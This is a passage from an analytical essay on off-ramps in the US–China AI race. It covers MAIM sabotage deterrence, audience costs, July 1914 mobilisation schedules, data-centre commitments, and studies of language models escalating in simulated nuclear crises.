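The target also needs a reason to take the exit. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that halting AI development would leave a state about as badly off as an attack would, because it loses the programme either way. Suppose finishing the project is worth 100, and the state sees an 80% chance that sabotage will stop it. If sabotage would destroy only the project, carrying on is worth 20 on average and stopping is worth nothing, so the state carries on.

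The attacker could threaten more damage. If successful sabotage also did 40 worth of damage to the state, carrying on would be worth 20 − 32, or −12, and stopping would be better. But threats of that size belong on the higher rungs of the escalation ladder. The attacker could instead promise not to touch a slower and safer project worth 30. The state would then do better to switch to that project, even without the threat of more damage.

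Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend MAIM along these lines in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They propose reserving sabotage for projects that use especially risky methods, above all recursive self-improvement, so that rivals have an incentive to choose safer ones. Even a state determined to race would have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down. This answers the objection well only if the attacker can tell safer projects from dangerous ones.

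The attacker must also limit its own AI development. Delaney expects that if China sabotaged American projects while expanding its own, the United States would escalate. He thinks a Chinese government worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI, which would make it easier for the United States to back down. Without those limits, the United States would, by backing down, give up its lead to the country that had just attacked it.

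### Whether states could see the danger coming

MAIM requires each state to know roughly how far its rival's AI project has progressed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) questions whether states can know this. Spies and satellites are best at tracking chips, computing power and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because the company had built it with much less infrastructure than American developers were using.

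The speed and dispersion of AI development make it harder to observe. A laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before its rivals understood what had happened. At least a dozen American laboratories were developing frontier models when the commentary appeared, some at several sites, and a rival would need to watch them all. Close ties between companies and the state probably make Chinese laboratories harder to infiltrate, although many Chinese developers publish their models.

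A state might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, wrongly conclude that a bid for superintelligence was under way, and attack. Or it might miss a new design that gives its rival the lead. Anyone who expects the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage will consider missing the breakthrough worse, and so will be inclined to attack on weak evidence. Each side also knows that the other is thinking this way, which gives both a reason to strike first.

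Better spying would not entirely solve this problem. A state with enough access to judge a rival's progress may also be able to steal the rival's methods. Hendrycks and colleagues list stealing model weights as a form of covert sabotage, so a target that caught an intruder might not know whether the intruder had come to watch, copy or destroy.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. They reply that any race to superintelligence has these problems, and that MAIM would reduce them through inspections and regular talks. They are right that abandoning MAIM would not make rival laboratories easier to monitor. But a mistaken estimate can do more harm when the government making it has prepared to attack on short notice.

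### Whether the red lines are clear enough

The thresholds on the sabotage ladder are fairly good by Schelling's standard, because everyone can tell a missile from a computer virus. But the AI development that is supposed to trigger the sabotage has no such clear boundary.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose recursive self-improvement as the red line and argue that disrupting a rival's large-scale attempt at it would clearly be justified. Delaney answers that self-improvement happens gradually. A developer can use what he calls salami-slicing, handing a little more of its research to AI each month or making each training run slightly larger than the last, without ever taking a step big enough to justify an attack.

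David Abecassis, another critic, worries that recursive self-improvement could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have the process taking months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier red line with a wider margin.

They also deny that deterrence needs exact red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested where the limit lies. Laws that require people to behave reasonably work without defining every case. If all other communication fails, they argue, a state can use a mild act of sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. Delaney considers the same possibility, reasoning that China would probably begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which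 would leave time to negotiate.

The comparison with cyberattacks is weaker than it looks. When a power grid goes down, both governments know it, even if they disagree about how to respond, but recursive self-improvement could be well advanced before an outsider knew it had begun. A mild act of sabotage can also serve as a warning only if the target notices it and identifies the cause, which the covert methods make unlikely. Vagueness does help preserve off-ramps, because a government that has never announced an exact red line can let a doubtful case pass, while one that has made a precise public threat may be forced to attack.

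### Whether sabotage would prevent a war or start one

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates the case that he and his RAND colleagues made against MAIM. He doubts the threat is credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack might also be able to block it. Mazarr and his colleagues also warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror," in which both governments prepare to strike, neither knows when the critical moment will arrive, and each grows more suspicious of the other.

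Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state seeking total dominance through superintelligence is the aggressor and that a rival that disables the project is defending itself, so they reject the charge that MAIM is the aggressive policy. They expect governments to accept this view as they come to understand the stakes, just as governments accepted a form of nuclear deterrence that would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

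Iran is a poor test, however, because it had no nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack, whereas both leading AI powers have them. Cyberattacks between those powers are already common, as Delaney notes, but a physical strike by one on the other's civilian data centres would go far beyond anything they have done to each other.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* supports the concern about instability. It first models a single round between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring both countries the most economic growth, but the stable result is that each sabotages the other. Allowing pre-emptive strikes in later versions makes the rivalry even less stable. Hendrycks and his co-authors, by contrast, hope that the threat of sabotage will usually make carrying it out unnecessary.

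Mazarr would rather make sabotage pointless. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they keep watching each other closely and investing enough that neither falls decisively behind. Most important, each would disperse and protect its AI systems and prepare its infrastructure for attacks. A state that can survive an attack has less need to strike first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

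This is nearly the opposite of what MAIM recommends. Delaney points out that supporters of MAIM should want data centres that rivals can spy on and disable by hacking, because rivals would then be less likely to use missiles. Supporters of racing should want to harden them. Hardening a data centre could make one government feel safe enough to wait, but it could also convince a rival that time to attack is running out.

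The disagreement comes largely from different views of how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects thousands of small steps, with AI advancing quickly in some fields and slowly in others, so there would be no single moment when a state could gain complete dominance. In that case, a state that is behind can safely wait. Hendrycks and Khoja think recursive self-improvement could carry one state far ahead within months, and that its rivals could not protect themselves by securing their own computers. Nobody can settle this in advance, but research into verification is useful either way, because it would help an attacker know when to stop and could show a more cautious government that it doesn't need to attack at all.

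### Simulated crises between language models

Governments have no experience of a contest like the one MAIM describes, and analysts have begun to use AI to simulate other kinds of crises. Payne, of King's College London, had three large language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) lead fictional nuclear powers against each other. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

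On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The ladder of 30 options, adapted from Kahn's, ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but no numbers or rankings. Sometimes an accident replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent was not told.

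No model chose any of the eight options that were concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. The mildest action the models took was a return to the starting position, which they chose 45 times (6.9% of their choices). When they de-escalated, they reduced the violence without offering the other side anything.

Payne suggests that training may have made the models reluctant to give in, or that they saw any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules are a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. Keeping the peace didn't count toward victory. A player that backed down while its opponent kept escalating lost territory. The game therefore had no safe off-ramp, so it can't show whether the models would have taken one.

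Deadlines changed the models' behaviour sharply. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight when the scenario set a time limit. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where all-out nuclear war scored 1,000. In one game it held back for most of 18 turns, then chose a campaign of nuclear strikes near the deadline. Gemini had predicted a conventional offensive, judging by GPT-5.2's record. Claude won all six of its games without deadlines but only two of six with them. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. Still, the pattern fits the worry that a state will gamble when it thinks a race is about to end.

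All three models recognised the step from conventional to nuclear weapons as the main threshold on the ladder and a difference in kind, yet at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. All-out nuclear war happened only three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because an accident worsened an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2. A threshold halts a conflict only if both sides expect it to, and these players often had more to gain by crossing it.

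Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from alerts to actual strikes. This casts doubt on the idea that early sabotage can serve as a warning, although the actions were far more violent than a cyberattack and the rules rewarded a strong reply. The accidents raise a similar doubt, because a player that escalated by accident had no way to prove it. Governments keep crisis channels partly for this reason.

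One exception was a game in which GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute over an alliance. Neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, even though one of them slowly lost territory.

### What the simulations say about AI advice

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of models in a simpler way. The team, from CSIS and Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios: 76 about nuclear escalation and 25 each about arms control, preventing other states from getting nuclear weapons, and deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. They changed the country the model was advising and added sentences about the stakes to produce 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to eight models five times, for about 380,000 responses.

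In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The results look very different from Payne's:

| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 3 | 8 |
| Format | Games of up to 40 turns against an opponent | Single questions, each asked five times |
| Options in a crisis | 30 | 5 |
| Nuclear use | In 95% of games | Under 2% of responses for every model |
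| Nuclear threat or use | In every game | 8% to 23% of responses, depending on the model |

Part of the gap arises because a game with dozens of moves has many more chances to include a nuclear strike than a single answer does. But the setting must also matter a great deal, because GPT-5.2, which took part in both studies, used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline and almost never recommended them in the benchmark. A model that gives restrained advice about one decision may behave differently when it has to win a contest over many turns.

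The models' advice also varied when the same prompt was repeated. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, with agreement ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Consistent advice was not necessarily cautious, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

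Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31% of responses) than when advising the United States (10%). Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate for three models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT and GLM.

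Neither study can show what a government would do with such advice. Leaders have other advisers and voters to answer to, and they may fear nuclear war in a way that a language model does not. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither study gave human experts the same tasks, although Payne cites an earlier war game between the United States and China in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security specialists. Both studies tested particular versions of models, so their findings may not apply to newer ones, and neither included a dispute over sabotaging AI.

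The studies are more useful for showing how AI advice can go wrong. A government that asked a model whether a rival had crossed a red line could get a different answer by asking again, naming another country or mentioning a deadline. Officials can test for all three effects before relying on the answer.

They can also check whether the question leaves out an off-ramp. Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of their prompts with "None of the above" as an additional choice. In arms control, where the original choices were to cooperate or refuse, the models took the new choice in 14 of 24 responses, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions.

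## How public commitments and fixed schedules close off retreat

Leaders sometimes give up an off-ramp on purpose, because a rival who knows they can retreat may wait for them to do it. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) illustrates this with the sale of a house. A buyer would pay up to $20,000, and the seller knows it. The buyer says he will stop at $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, with $5,000 forfeited if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

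Schelling compared public commitment to burning the bridges behind you. He thought union leaders did this when they persuaded their members that an employer could easily afford a wage of $2. If the members would throw out any negotiator who accepted $1.60, the employer has to take the demand seriously. A government can likewise stir up opinion at home until the public will accept no concessions. The tactic works only if the public can see both the original demand and the final result, so two sides that fear a deadlock may agree to negotiate in secret.

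The tactic fails badly when both sides use it. Suppose the buyer posts a binding offer of $16,000 on the same day that the seller posts a binding demand for $19,000. There is no sale, even if both would have accepted $17,500. Schelling also noticed that a person who can't receive messages has an advantage in such a contest, because nobody can talk him out of committing, but this also means nobody can offer him a way out.

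### The commitment trap

A threat can commit whoever makes it to carrying it out, even if they would rather keep their options open. In *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, Sagan (2000) examined the American policy of hinting at nuclear retaliation for a chemical or biological attack. Such a threat deters an attack if the harm from retaliation, multiplied by the probability of retaliation, is greater than what the attacker hopes to gain.

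Sagan lists five things that affect how likely retaliation seems: the interests at stake, the harm a counter-attack would do, the leader's general reputation, the legitimacy of the response, and the damage to the leader's reputation if he does nothing. An adversary can estimate the first four before anyone makes a threat, and has good reason to discount what a leader says about them in a crisis. A threat therefore adds credibility only by making inaction more damaging to the leader's reputation. Sagan calls this a commitment trap because it may force the leader to do something he would otherwise have avoided.

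A threat can deter attacks and still make nuclear war more likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of a chemical attack during a crisis and a 10% chance that the president would respond to an attack with nuclear weapons. The risk of nuclear use is then 2%. If a public threat of nuclear retaliation cuts the chance of an attack to 8% but raises the chance of a nuclear response to 40%, the risk of nuclear use rises to 3.2%, even though attacks are less than half as likely. The threat would have to cut the chance of an attack below 5% to make nuclear use less likely than before. That may be impossible if some attacks happen by accident or without orders, since threats do little to prevent those.

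Sagan's main historical example is the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962 President Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if offensive missiles appeared in Cuba. When American officials discovered Soviet missiles there in October, Kennedy felt bound by his warning. "Last month I should have said that we don't care," he told his advisers. He then publicly threatened to treat any nuclear missile fired from Cuba at any country in the Americas as a Soviet attack requiring full retaliation. If one had been fired by mistake, he would have been under great pressure to start a nuclear war.

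Vague threats are meant to leave a government room to retreat. In the 1991 Gulf War, the first President Bush privately ruled out nuclear retaliation even if Iraq used chemical weapons, but publicly left the question open. Staying vague takes discipline, though, and large governments have little of it. Sagan describes how American officials in the 1990s repeatedly went beyond the stated policy. In March 1998 the general in charge of the country's nuclear forces told reporters that nuclear weapons "will be used" against rogue states that used weapons of mass destruction. The press reported remarks like his as official policy, so a president could end up with a commitment he had never decided to make.

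### How the price of retreat rises

In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, James Fearon (1994) modelled how pressure not to back down can build during a crisis. Two leaders must choose at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down loses whatever the dispute was about and also incurs an audience cost, a penalty from voters, elites or allies for making a public threat and then abandoning it. This penalty grows as the confrontation goes on.

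Suppose two countries claim the same island. Either leader would lose 10 by giving it up and 30 in a war. Leader A also loses 4 in public support for each week of confrontation before he backs down, while Leader B loses 2.

| Weeks of confrontation | Cost to A of backing down | Cost to B of backing down | Cost of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 22 | 16 | 30 |
| 5 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
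| 10 | 50 | 30 | 30 |

After the fifth week, A would rather fight than back down. B can see this, and for another five weeks he would still rather back down than fight, so he should retreat. But if B also lost 4 a week, both would come to prefer war at the same time, and they would fight over an island that neither considered worth a war.

Threats also become informative because backing down does a leader more political damage the longer a crisis lasts. A leader who would never fight has good reason to back down early, so one who has not done so after a month is probably willing to fight. In Fearon's model, the side whose domestic audience would punish retreat more severely is less likely to back down. Military strength has no direct effect once the crisis begins, because both sides took it into account when they decided to start.

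The model implies that leaders can take an off-ramp with the least damage at the beginning, when they know least about each other. The expected length of the resulting peace may also matter. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) argues that a country will accept a large audience cost today only if it expects the peace to be stable.

Fearon suggested that democracies make more credible threats because they have stronger audiences. In *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, Slantchev (2012) points out that this was a working hypothesis, not a result of the model. He also identifies several of the model's assumptions, including that backing down can eventually become worse than war, and that one side's threats don't make it harder for the other side to concede. In practice, a public threat often makes it harder for the opponent to concede, because the opponent has an audience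 too.

### What survey experiments found

Audience costs are difficult to observe directly, since leaders who expect to be punished heavily for an empty threat will avoid making one. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, got around this by asking Americans about an imaginary crisis in which one country invades another. In some versions the president stayed out, and in others he threatened to intervene and then did nothing. The invasion went unopposed either way, but approval of the president was 16 percentage points lower after the empty threat. The drop was larger if he had gone beyond words before backing down, for example by making a show of force.

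If people dislike empty threats because they dislike inconsistency, they should also punish a president who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested this in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015) on 2,226 people recruited online in 2014. They used nearly the same story but varied both what the president said and what he did.

| What the president said | What he then did | Approval |
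|---|---|---|
| He would stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| He would send troops if the attack continued | Stayed out | 29% |
| He would send troops if the attack continued | Sent troops | 53% |
| He would stay out | Sent troops | 41% |

The public punished the president for both kinds of inconsistency, but more for backing out of a threat. He lost 22 points if he threatened to go to war and then stayed out, compared with staying out all along. He lost 12 points if he said he would stay out and then went to war, compared with going in as he had threatened.

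The same figures show that a president who has promised to stay out is 10 points more popular if he keeps his word than if he fights, while one who has threatened to intervene is 24 points more popular if he fights than if he stays out. If a president cared only about approval, making the threat would be enough to change his choice from staying out to intervening.

Levy and colleagues offer two possible reasons why backing in loses a president less support than backing out. People were more likely to assume that a president who joined a war after promising to stay out had learned something new. They may also have understood his promise as applying only for the time being, whereas the president who made a threat said exactly what would trigger it. Presidents can exploit the public's willingness to forgive a change of mind, and in one version of the experiment a president who cited new information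 gained support by backing out.

These experiments show that the penalty exists, but not that it is large enough to change what a president does. Respondents read about a president's decision to send troops without learning how many soldiers died or whether they won. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, object that Tomz never compared the penalty for backing down with the political penalty for going to war. A president who expects heavy casualties might accept losing 22 points now to avoid losing more later. The size of the penalty may also depend on the subject of the dispute. *Trade Rage* (Casler and Clark, 2021) reports a similar experiment on tariff threats, which found that audience costs work differently in trade disputes than in military ones.

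### What the historical record shows

In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in real crises after 1945 and found hardly any. They believe surveys exaggerate the effect because the questions draw attention to the broken threat in a way that news coverage may not.

One reason this is rare is that leaders seldom make threats they cannot back out of. Snyder and Borghard cite an earlier study of twentieth-century crises that found no case in which a leader used a threat to create a commitment he did not already have. Leaders preferred to warn of unspecified "grave consequences," so they could later claim that the rival had not quite crossed the line or that a mild response had fulfilled the threat. Those who issued clear ultimatums nearly always intended to fight anyway.

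Voters also seem to care more about the policy than about their leader's consistency. The best evidence for audience costs would be a public that opposed a war, heard its leader threaten one, and then punished him for not starting it. Snyder and Borghard found no clear case of this. Where leaders did suffer for backing down, the public had usually wanted a hard line before the threat. Their example is Fashoda, a village on the Nile where British and French forces confronted each other in 1898. The British government published its uncompromising diplomatic correspondence, which seemed to commit it to that position, but the public was already furious with the French.

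The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached similar conclusions in 2012 after studying great-power crises from the nineteenth century to the Cold War. As Slantchev summarises his case, democratic leaders avoid tying their hands, their opponents take little notice when they do tie them, and other factors explain the outcomes better. One of Trachtenberg's cases is the Moroccan crisis of 1911, in which the British minister David Lloyd George warned Germany in a speech. According to passages quoted in the course notes *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*, Trachtenberg thinks Britain wanted only to show that it would fight if Germany asked for too much, and was not trying to make its own retreat impossible.

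Slantchev replies that these arguments undermine each other. Leaders take great care to avoid public threats, which would be strange if such threats didn't bind them. But if the threats do bind them, their opponents would be foolish to ignore them. He also finds audience costs in Trachtenberg's own evidence. In the same 1911 crisis, the German foreign minister deliberately stirred up nationalist feeling, and his government suffered heavy political damage when it had to settle for less than the public expected.

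In *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, Gartzke and Lupu (2012) have their own doubts about audience cost theory but think case studies are a poor way to test it. If audience costs work by discouraging leaders from making threats they might abandon, the historical record will contain few of the cases that would prove the theory.

The critics have seriously weakened the claim that democracies win crises by making it hard for themselves to back down. But a narrower claim matters for off-ramps and holds up fairly well: leaders behave as if clear public threats could trap them, and they try to stay vague. Kennedy believed he was trapped, whether or not voters would have punished him. Snyder and Borghard dispute that audience costs explain the Cuban crisis, but Sagan's argument doesn't depend on voters alone, because Kennedy and his advisers also worried about what Moscow and America's allies would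 conclude. The danger seems greatest when a threat is specific and the public already wants a fight.

### July 1914

A threat makes it damaging to back down. A military schedule can also close off retreat, because nobody has prepared an alternative to it. The standard example is the outbreak of the First World War.

On 28 July 1914 Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, a month after a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to its throne. Russia supported Serbia, Germany supported Austria-Hungary, and France was Russia's ally. Each of these powers had a plan for mobilisation, which meant calling up its reservists and sending them to the frontier by train. The railway timetables took months to prepare, and officers dreaded changing them.

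On 29 July 1914 Tsar Nicholas II approved a general mobilisation, then cancelled it that evening after a telegram from his cousin, Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany. Nicholas wanted to mobilise only against Austria-Hungary, but his generals objected that a partial mobilisation would ruin the general one if Germany entered the war. The next day his foreign minister persuaded him to restore the order for general mobilisation. The Russian chief of staff had promised to smash his telephone once he received that order, so that the tsar could not reach him to cancel it again. Schelling's negotiator also makes himself unreachable, but he does it to put pressure on an opponent.

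Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. It planned to send most of its army west through Belgium, defeat France in about six weeks, and then turn east before Russia was ready. Every day of Russian mobilisation therefore used up time the plan depended on. The plan also required German troops to seize the Belgian city of Liège within days. Russia's army could have mobilised and then waited at the frontier, but Germany's mobilisation led almost directly to an invasion.

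On the afternoon of 1 August 1914, a telegram from the German ambassador in London suggested that Britain might keep France out of the war if Germany did not attack France. The Kaiser was delighted and told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, to send the whole army east. Moltke refused. He said that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men, and that the Kaiser would end up with a disorganised crowd without supplies. In 1913, the General Staff had stopped preparing a separate plan for a war in the east. The Kaiser did order a halt at the border of Luxembourg, although a few soldiers had already crossed it. That night a message from King George V made clear that the ambassador had misunderstood, and the Kaiser told Moltke to go ahead.

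In *War by Timetable* (1969), the British historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that none of the powers had wanted a general war in 1914, and that their mobilisation schedules dragged them into one. The German historian Fritz Fischer argued instead that Germany's leaders had accepted the risk of a European war, and to some extent wanted one, because they hoped to dominate the continent and feared Russia's growing strength. Trachtenberg, long before he wrote about audience costs, rejected the idea that generals had trapped ignorant politicians. In his view, the politicians knew that mobilisation meant war, and the Russians ordered it because they had concluded that war was coming anyway.

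The events of that week support Fischer and Trachtenberg on the main point. The Tsar stopped a general mobilisation with one order, and the Kaiser halted his army at a border, so leaders who wanted to interrupt the schedules could do so at least briefly. Even Moltke, who refused, may have been unwilling rather than unable. After the war Hermann von Staab, a German general who specialised in railways, was so annoyed by the suggestion that the trains could not have moved the armies east that he wrote a book to rebut it. He calculated that four of the seven western armies could have been in the east by 15 August.

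But the plans still mattered. On the one afternoon when the Kaiser thought he could limit the war to the east, he asked his staff to do so, and they had no plan ready. Germany's leaders had let the eastern plan lapse in peacetime, when nobody was thinking about a way out.

### Vows to win the AI race

American leaders have publicly committed themselves to winning in AI. When President Trump launched the action plan *Winning the Race* in July 2025, he declared that America was going to win. Whether voters would punish him or a successor for easing off is a matter of inference, because the experiments described above were about invasions and tariffs, and voters might not see a slowdown in AI as similar to either.

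A vow to win the AI race is a weak commitment by Snyder and Borghard's standards, because it sets no deadline and doesn't define winning. A president who wanted to slow down could point to America's lead in models or chips and announce that the country had won. The vow is also not a threat in Fearon's sense, because it doesn't specify what America will do if China takes a particular step.

Officials and legislators who believe that China would use advanced AI to dominate the United States are probably a larger obstacle to a slowdown than a president's vow to win the AI race. They would oppose slowing down even if no president had ever mentioned a race. Changing the slogan would do little to win them over, because they would need a reason to think that slowing down was safe.

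The rhetoric may do more harm in Beijing. The Chinese conference participant complained that the plan's opening line hurt advocates of guardrails. This is only one person's account, but it fits the objection to Fearon's model that a public challenge can make it harder for the other side to concede. A Chinese official who proposes restraint can now be accused of giving in to America. China's leaders have constrained themselves less, since their main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI and so they have no public promise to build it first. Still, Slantchev's example of Russia in 1878, when nationalist feeling pushed the government into refusing concessions, suggests that an autocracy can't always ignore its public.

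Precise threats would be much more dangerous than slogans. Sagan was writing about chemical weapons, but his argument applies almost directly to the proposal by Hendrycks and his co-authors that governments publicise their sabotage ladders. Suppose a president had announced that the United States would disable any Chinese data centre engaged in recursive self-improvement, and intelligence analysts then concluded with 60% confidence that one was. He could have waited for better evidence if he had made no announcement, but now waiting would look like backing down, and he might have to attack despite the 40% chance that the analysts were wrong.

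Public promises of restraint, including developers' safety pledges, can also bind those who make them. But if voters and customers react as the people in Levy's experiment did, they will punish leaders less for breaking a promise to hold back than for abandoning a promise to fight. Public commitments would then slightly favour racing, even if each side made equal numbers of both kinds of promise.

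### Data centres and investors

Companies have also committed money. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle joined President Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. In November 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected to end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion. The commitments average $175 billion a year, nearly nine times that revenue, so OpenAI could meet them only if its revenue grew enormously or investors kept supplying money.

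A company that overbuilt because it was racing may have good reasons to keep going even after it has come to regret the race. Suppose a data centre costs 100 to build and will earn 50. It isn't worth starting, but once the owner has spent 70, the remaining 30 buys earnings of 50, so it makes sense to finish. This is different from the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something just because you have already paid for it, since the owner is comparing only future spending with future earnings.

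Debt makes it harder for a company to stop. Any company that leaves its data centres idle for a year loses that year's income, but one that borrowed to build them must also keep making its loan payments. The chips lose value in the meantime, since companies usually write them off over about five or six years. If a cluster of chips costs $10 billion and lasts six years, leaving it idle for one year wastes about $1.7 billion.

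A developer that stops training more capable models doesn't have to leave its chips idle, though, because it can use many of them to run its existing models for customers. Moltke said he could not turn his trains around, but a data centre can switch tasks much more easily. The cost of a pause therefore depends on whether demand for existing models would fill the spare capacity. It might for a few months. Over a longer period, customers could leave for a competitor with something better, and the developer would again face the problem of exposure.

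Investors' reaction to a slowdown is harder to predict. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value after DeepSeek's cheap R1 model raised doubts about how many chips AI developers would need. An announced slowdown could plausibly have a similar effect on companies whose share prices depend on expectations of rapid growth. But investors don't always reward spending. Meta's shares fell by about 11% on 30 October 2025, the day after it reported a large tax charge and said it would spend much more on AI. Some shareholders might welcome a pause that reduced spending, particularly if competitors paused too.

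Executives' statements suggest that they fear falling behind more than wasting money. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the greater risk. If he meant it, he would keep building even with no debts and very patient shareholders. In that case, investment looks more like a result of the race than its cause. Fischer similarly thought the timetables mattered less than the ambitions of the people who approved them.

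Some companies have kept the option to withdraw from their building plans. In April 2025 Microsoft said it was slowing or pausing some early projects, including a $1 billion development in Ohio, while it continued to spend heavily elsewhere. In October 2025 Meta announced an arrangement for its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana that goes further. A joint venture owned mostly by funds of the investment firm Blue Owl is building the site for about $27 billion, and Meta will rent it on a four-year initial lease with options to extend. If Meta leaves during the first sixteen years, it may have to compensate the venture for any fall in the site's value, up to a fixed limit. Meta negotiated these terms for commercial reasons, but they allow it to leave on a known date and at a capped cost.

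## Backing down without losing face

Kennedy felt trapped by his own warning in October 1962, yet within two weeks he and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had both stepped back, partly by helping each other save face. In crisis bargaining, face is a leader's standing with the people watching a dispute, who may include voters, generals, allies and the rival. A leader loses face when those people think he gave in to pressure. Audience costs are one form of this loss, but a leader who never made a threat can also lose face, for example by obeying an ultimatum.

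Two settlements can have the same terms but differ greatly in how much face a party loses by accepting them. Suppose a baker and a florist share a loading bay, and the florist shouts across the street that the baker must stop using it on Fridays. The baker has no Friday deliveries, but he responds by refusing to move his van. A week later the landlord posts a timetable that gives Fridays to the florist and the other weekdays to the baker, and the baker accepts it at once.

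States can also fight over things of little practical value. Japan controls the uninhabited Senkaku Islands, which China claims and calls the Diaoyu Islands. In *More Significance than Value*, Hall (2019) argues that nothing about the islands themselves justifies the risk of war. He attributes the dispute's escalation largely to their growing symbolic importance and their role in each country's domestic politics.

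Recent surveys suggest that many Chinese people see bargaining as different from surrendering. The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026) describes a survey of 2,506 adults that found the public "ready to deal but not back down" in the trade dispute with the United States, and keen for Beijing to be treated as an equal. China Pulse's *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors* (2026) reports that a plurality would support negotiating over South China Sea claims if the Philippines reduced its military cooperation with the United States.

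Leaders and mediators have several ways to make a retreat look more like a bargain:

| Device | How it protects face | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secret concession | The public doesn't learn what the leader gave up | A minister quietly drops a tariff a month after the dispute ends |
| Ambiguous wording | Each side can describe the outcome in its own way | A joint statement regrets a collision without naming who caused it |
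| Third-party proposal | The leader accepts a mediator's idea instead of a rival's demand | Both sides adopt a ceasefire line drawn by the UN |
| Simultaneous steps | Neither side has to move first | Two armies leave a bridge at noon |
| Milder policy | The leader still does something | A government imposes sanctions after threatening an air strike |
| Goal redefined as achieved | The leader stops because he has succeeded | A navy ends a patrol and announces that smuggling has fallen |

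A Brookings commentary on the 2014 protests in Hong Kong argues that an off-ramp must seem reasonable or even honourable to the person taking it, whatever the side offering it thinks. It criticises the Chinese authorities for calling the protesters lawbreakers challenging the power of the state, since people who accept that description have little reason to go home.

### The Cuban missile crisis

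On 16 October 1962 Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Most of his advisers at first favoured bombing the sites. The air force could not promise to destroy every missile. The bombs would also have killed Soviet soldiers, forcing Khrushchev to choose between retaliation and public humiliation.

Kennedy instead chose a naval blockade, which he announced on 22 October. Khrushchev could comply by telling his ships to turn round. Kennedy called it a quarantine because a blockade is an act of war under international law. He limited it to weapons, so food and fuel could still reach Cuba, and he kept the option of an air strike. The advisers who wanted to bomb objected, with good reason, that a blockade did nothing about the missiles already on the island. Soviet crews kept working on them while the two governments exchanged letters.

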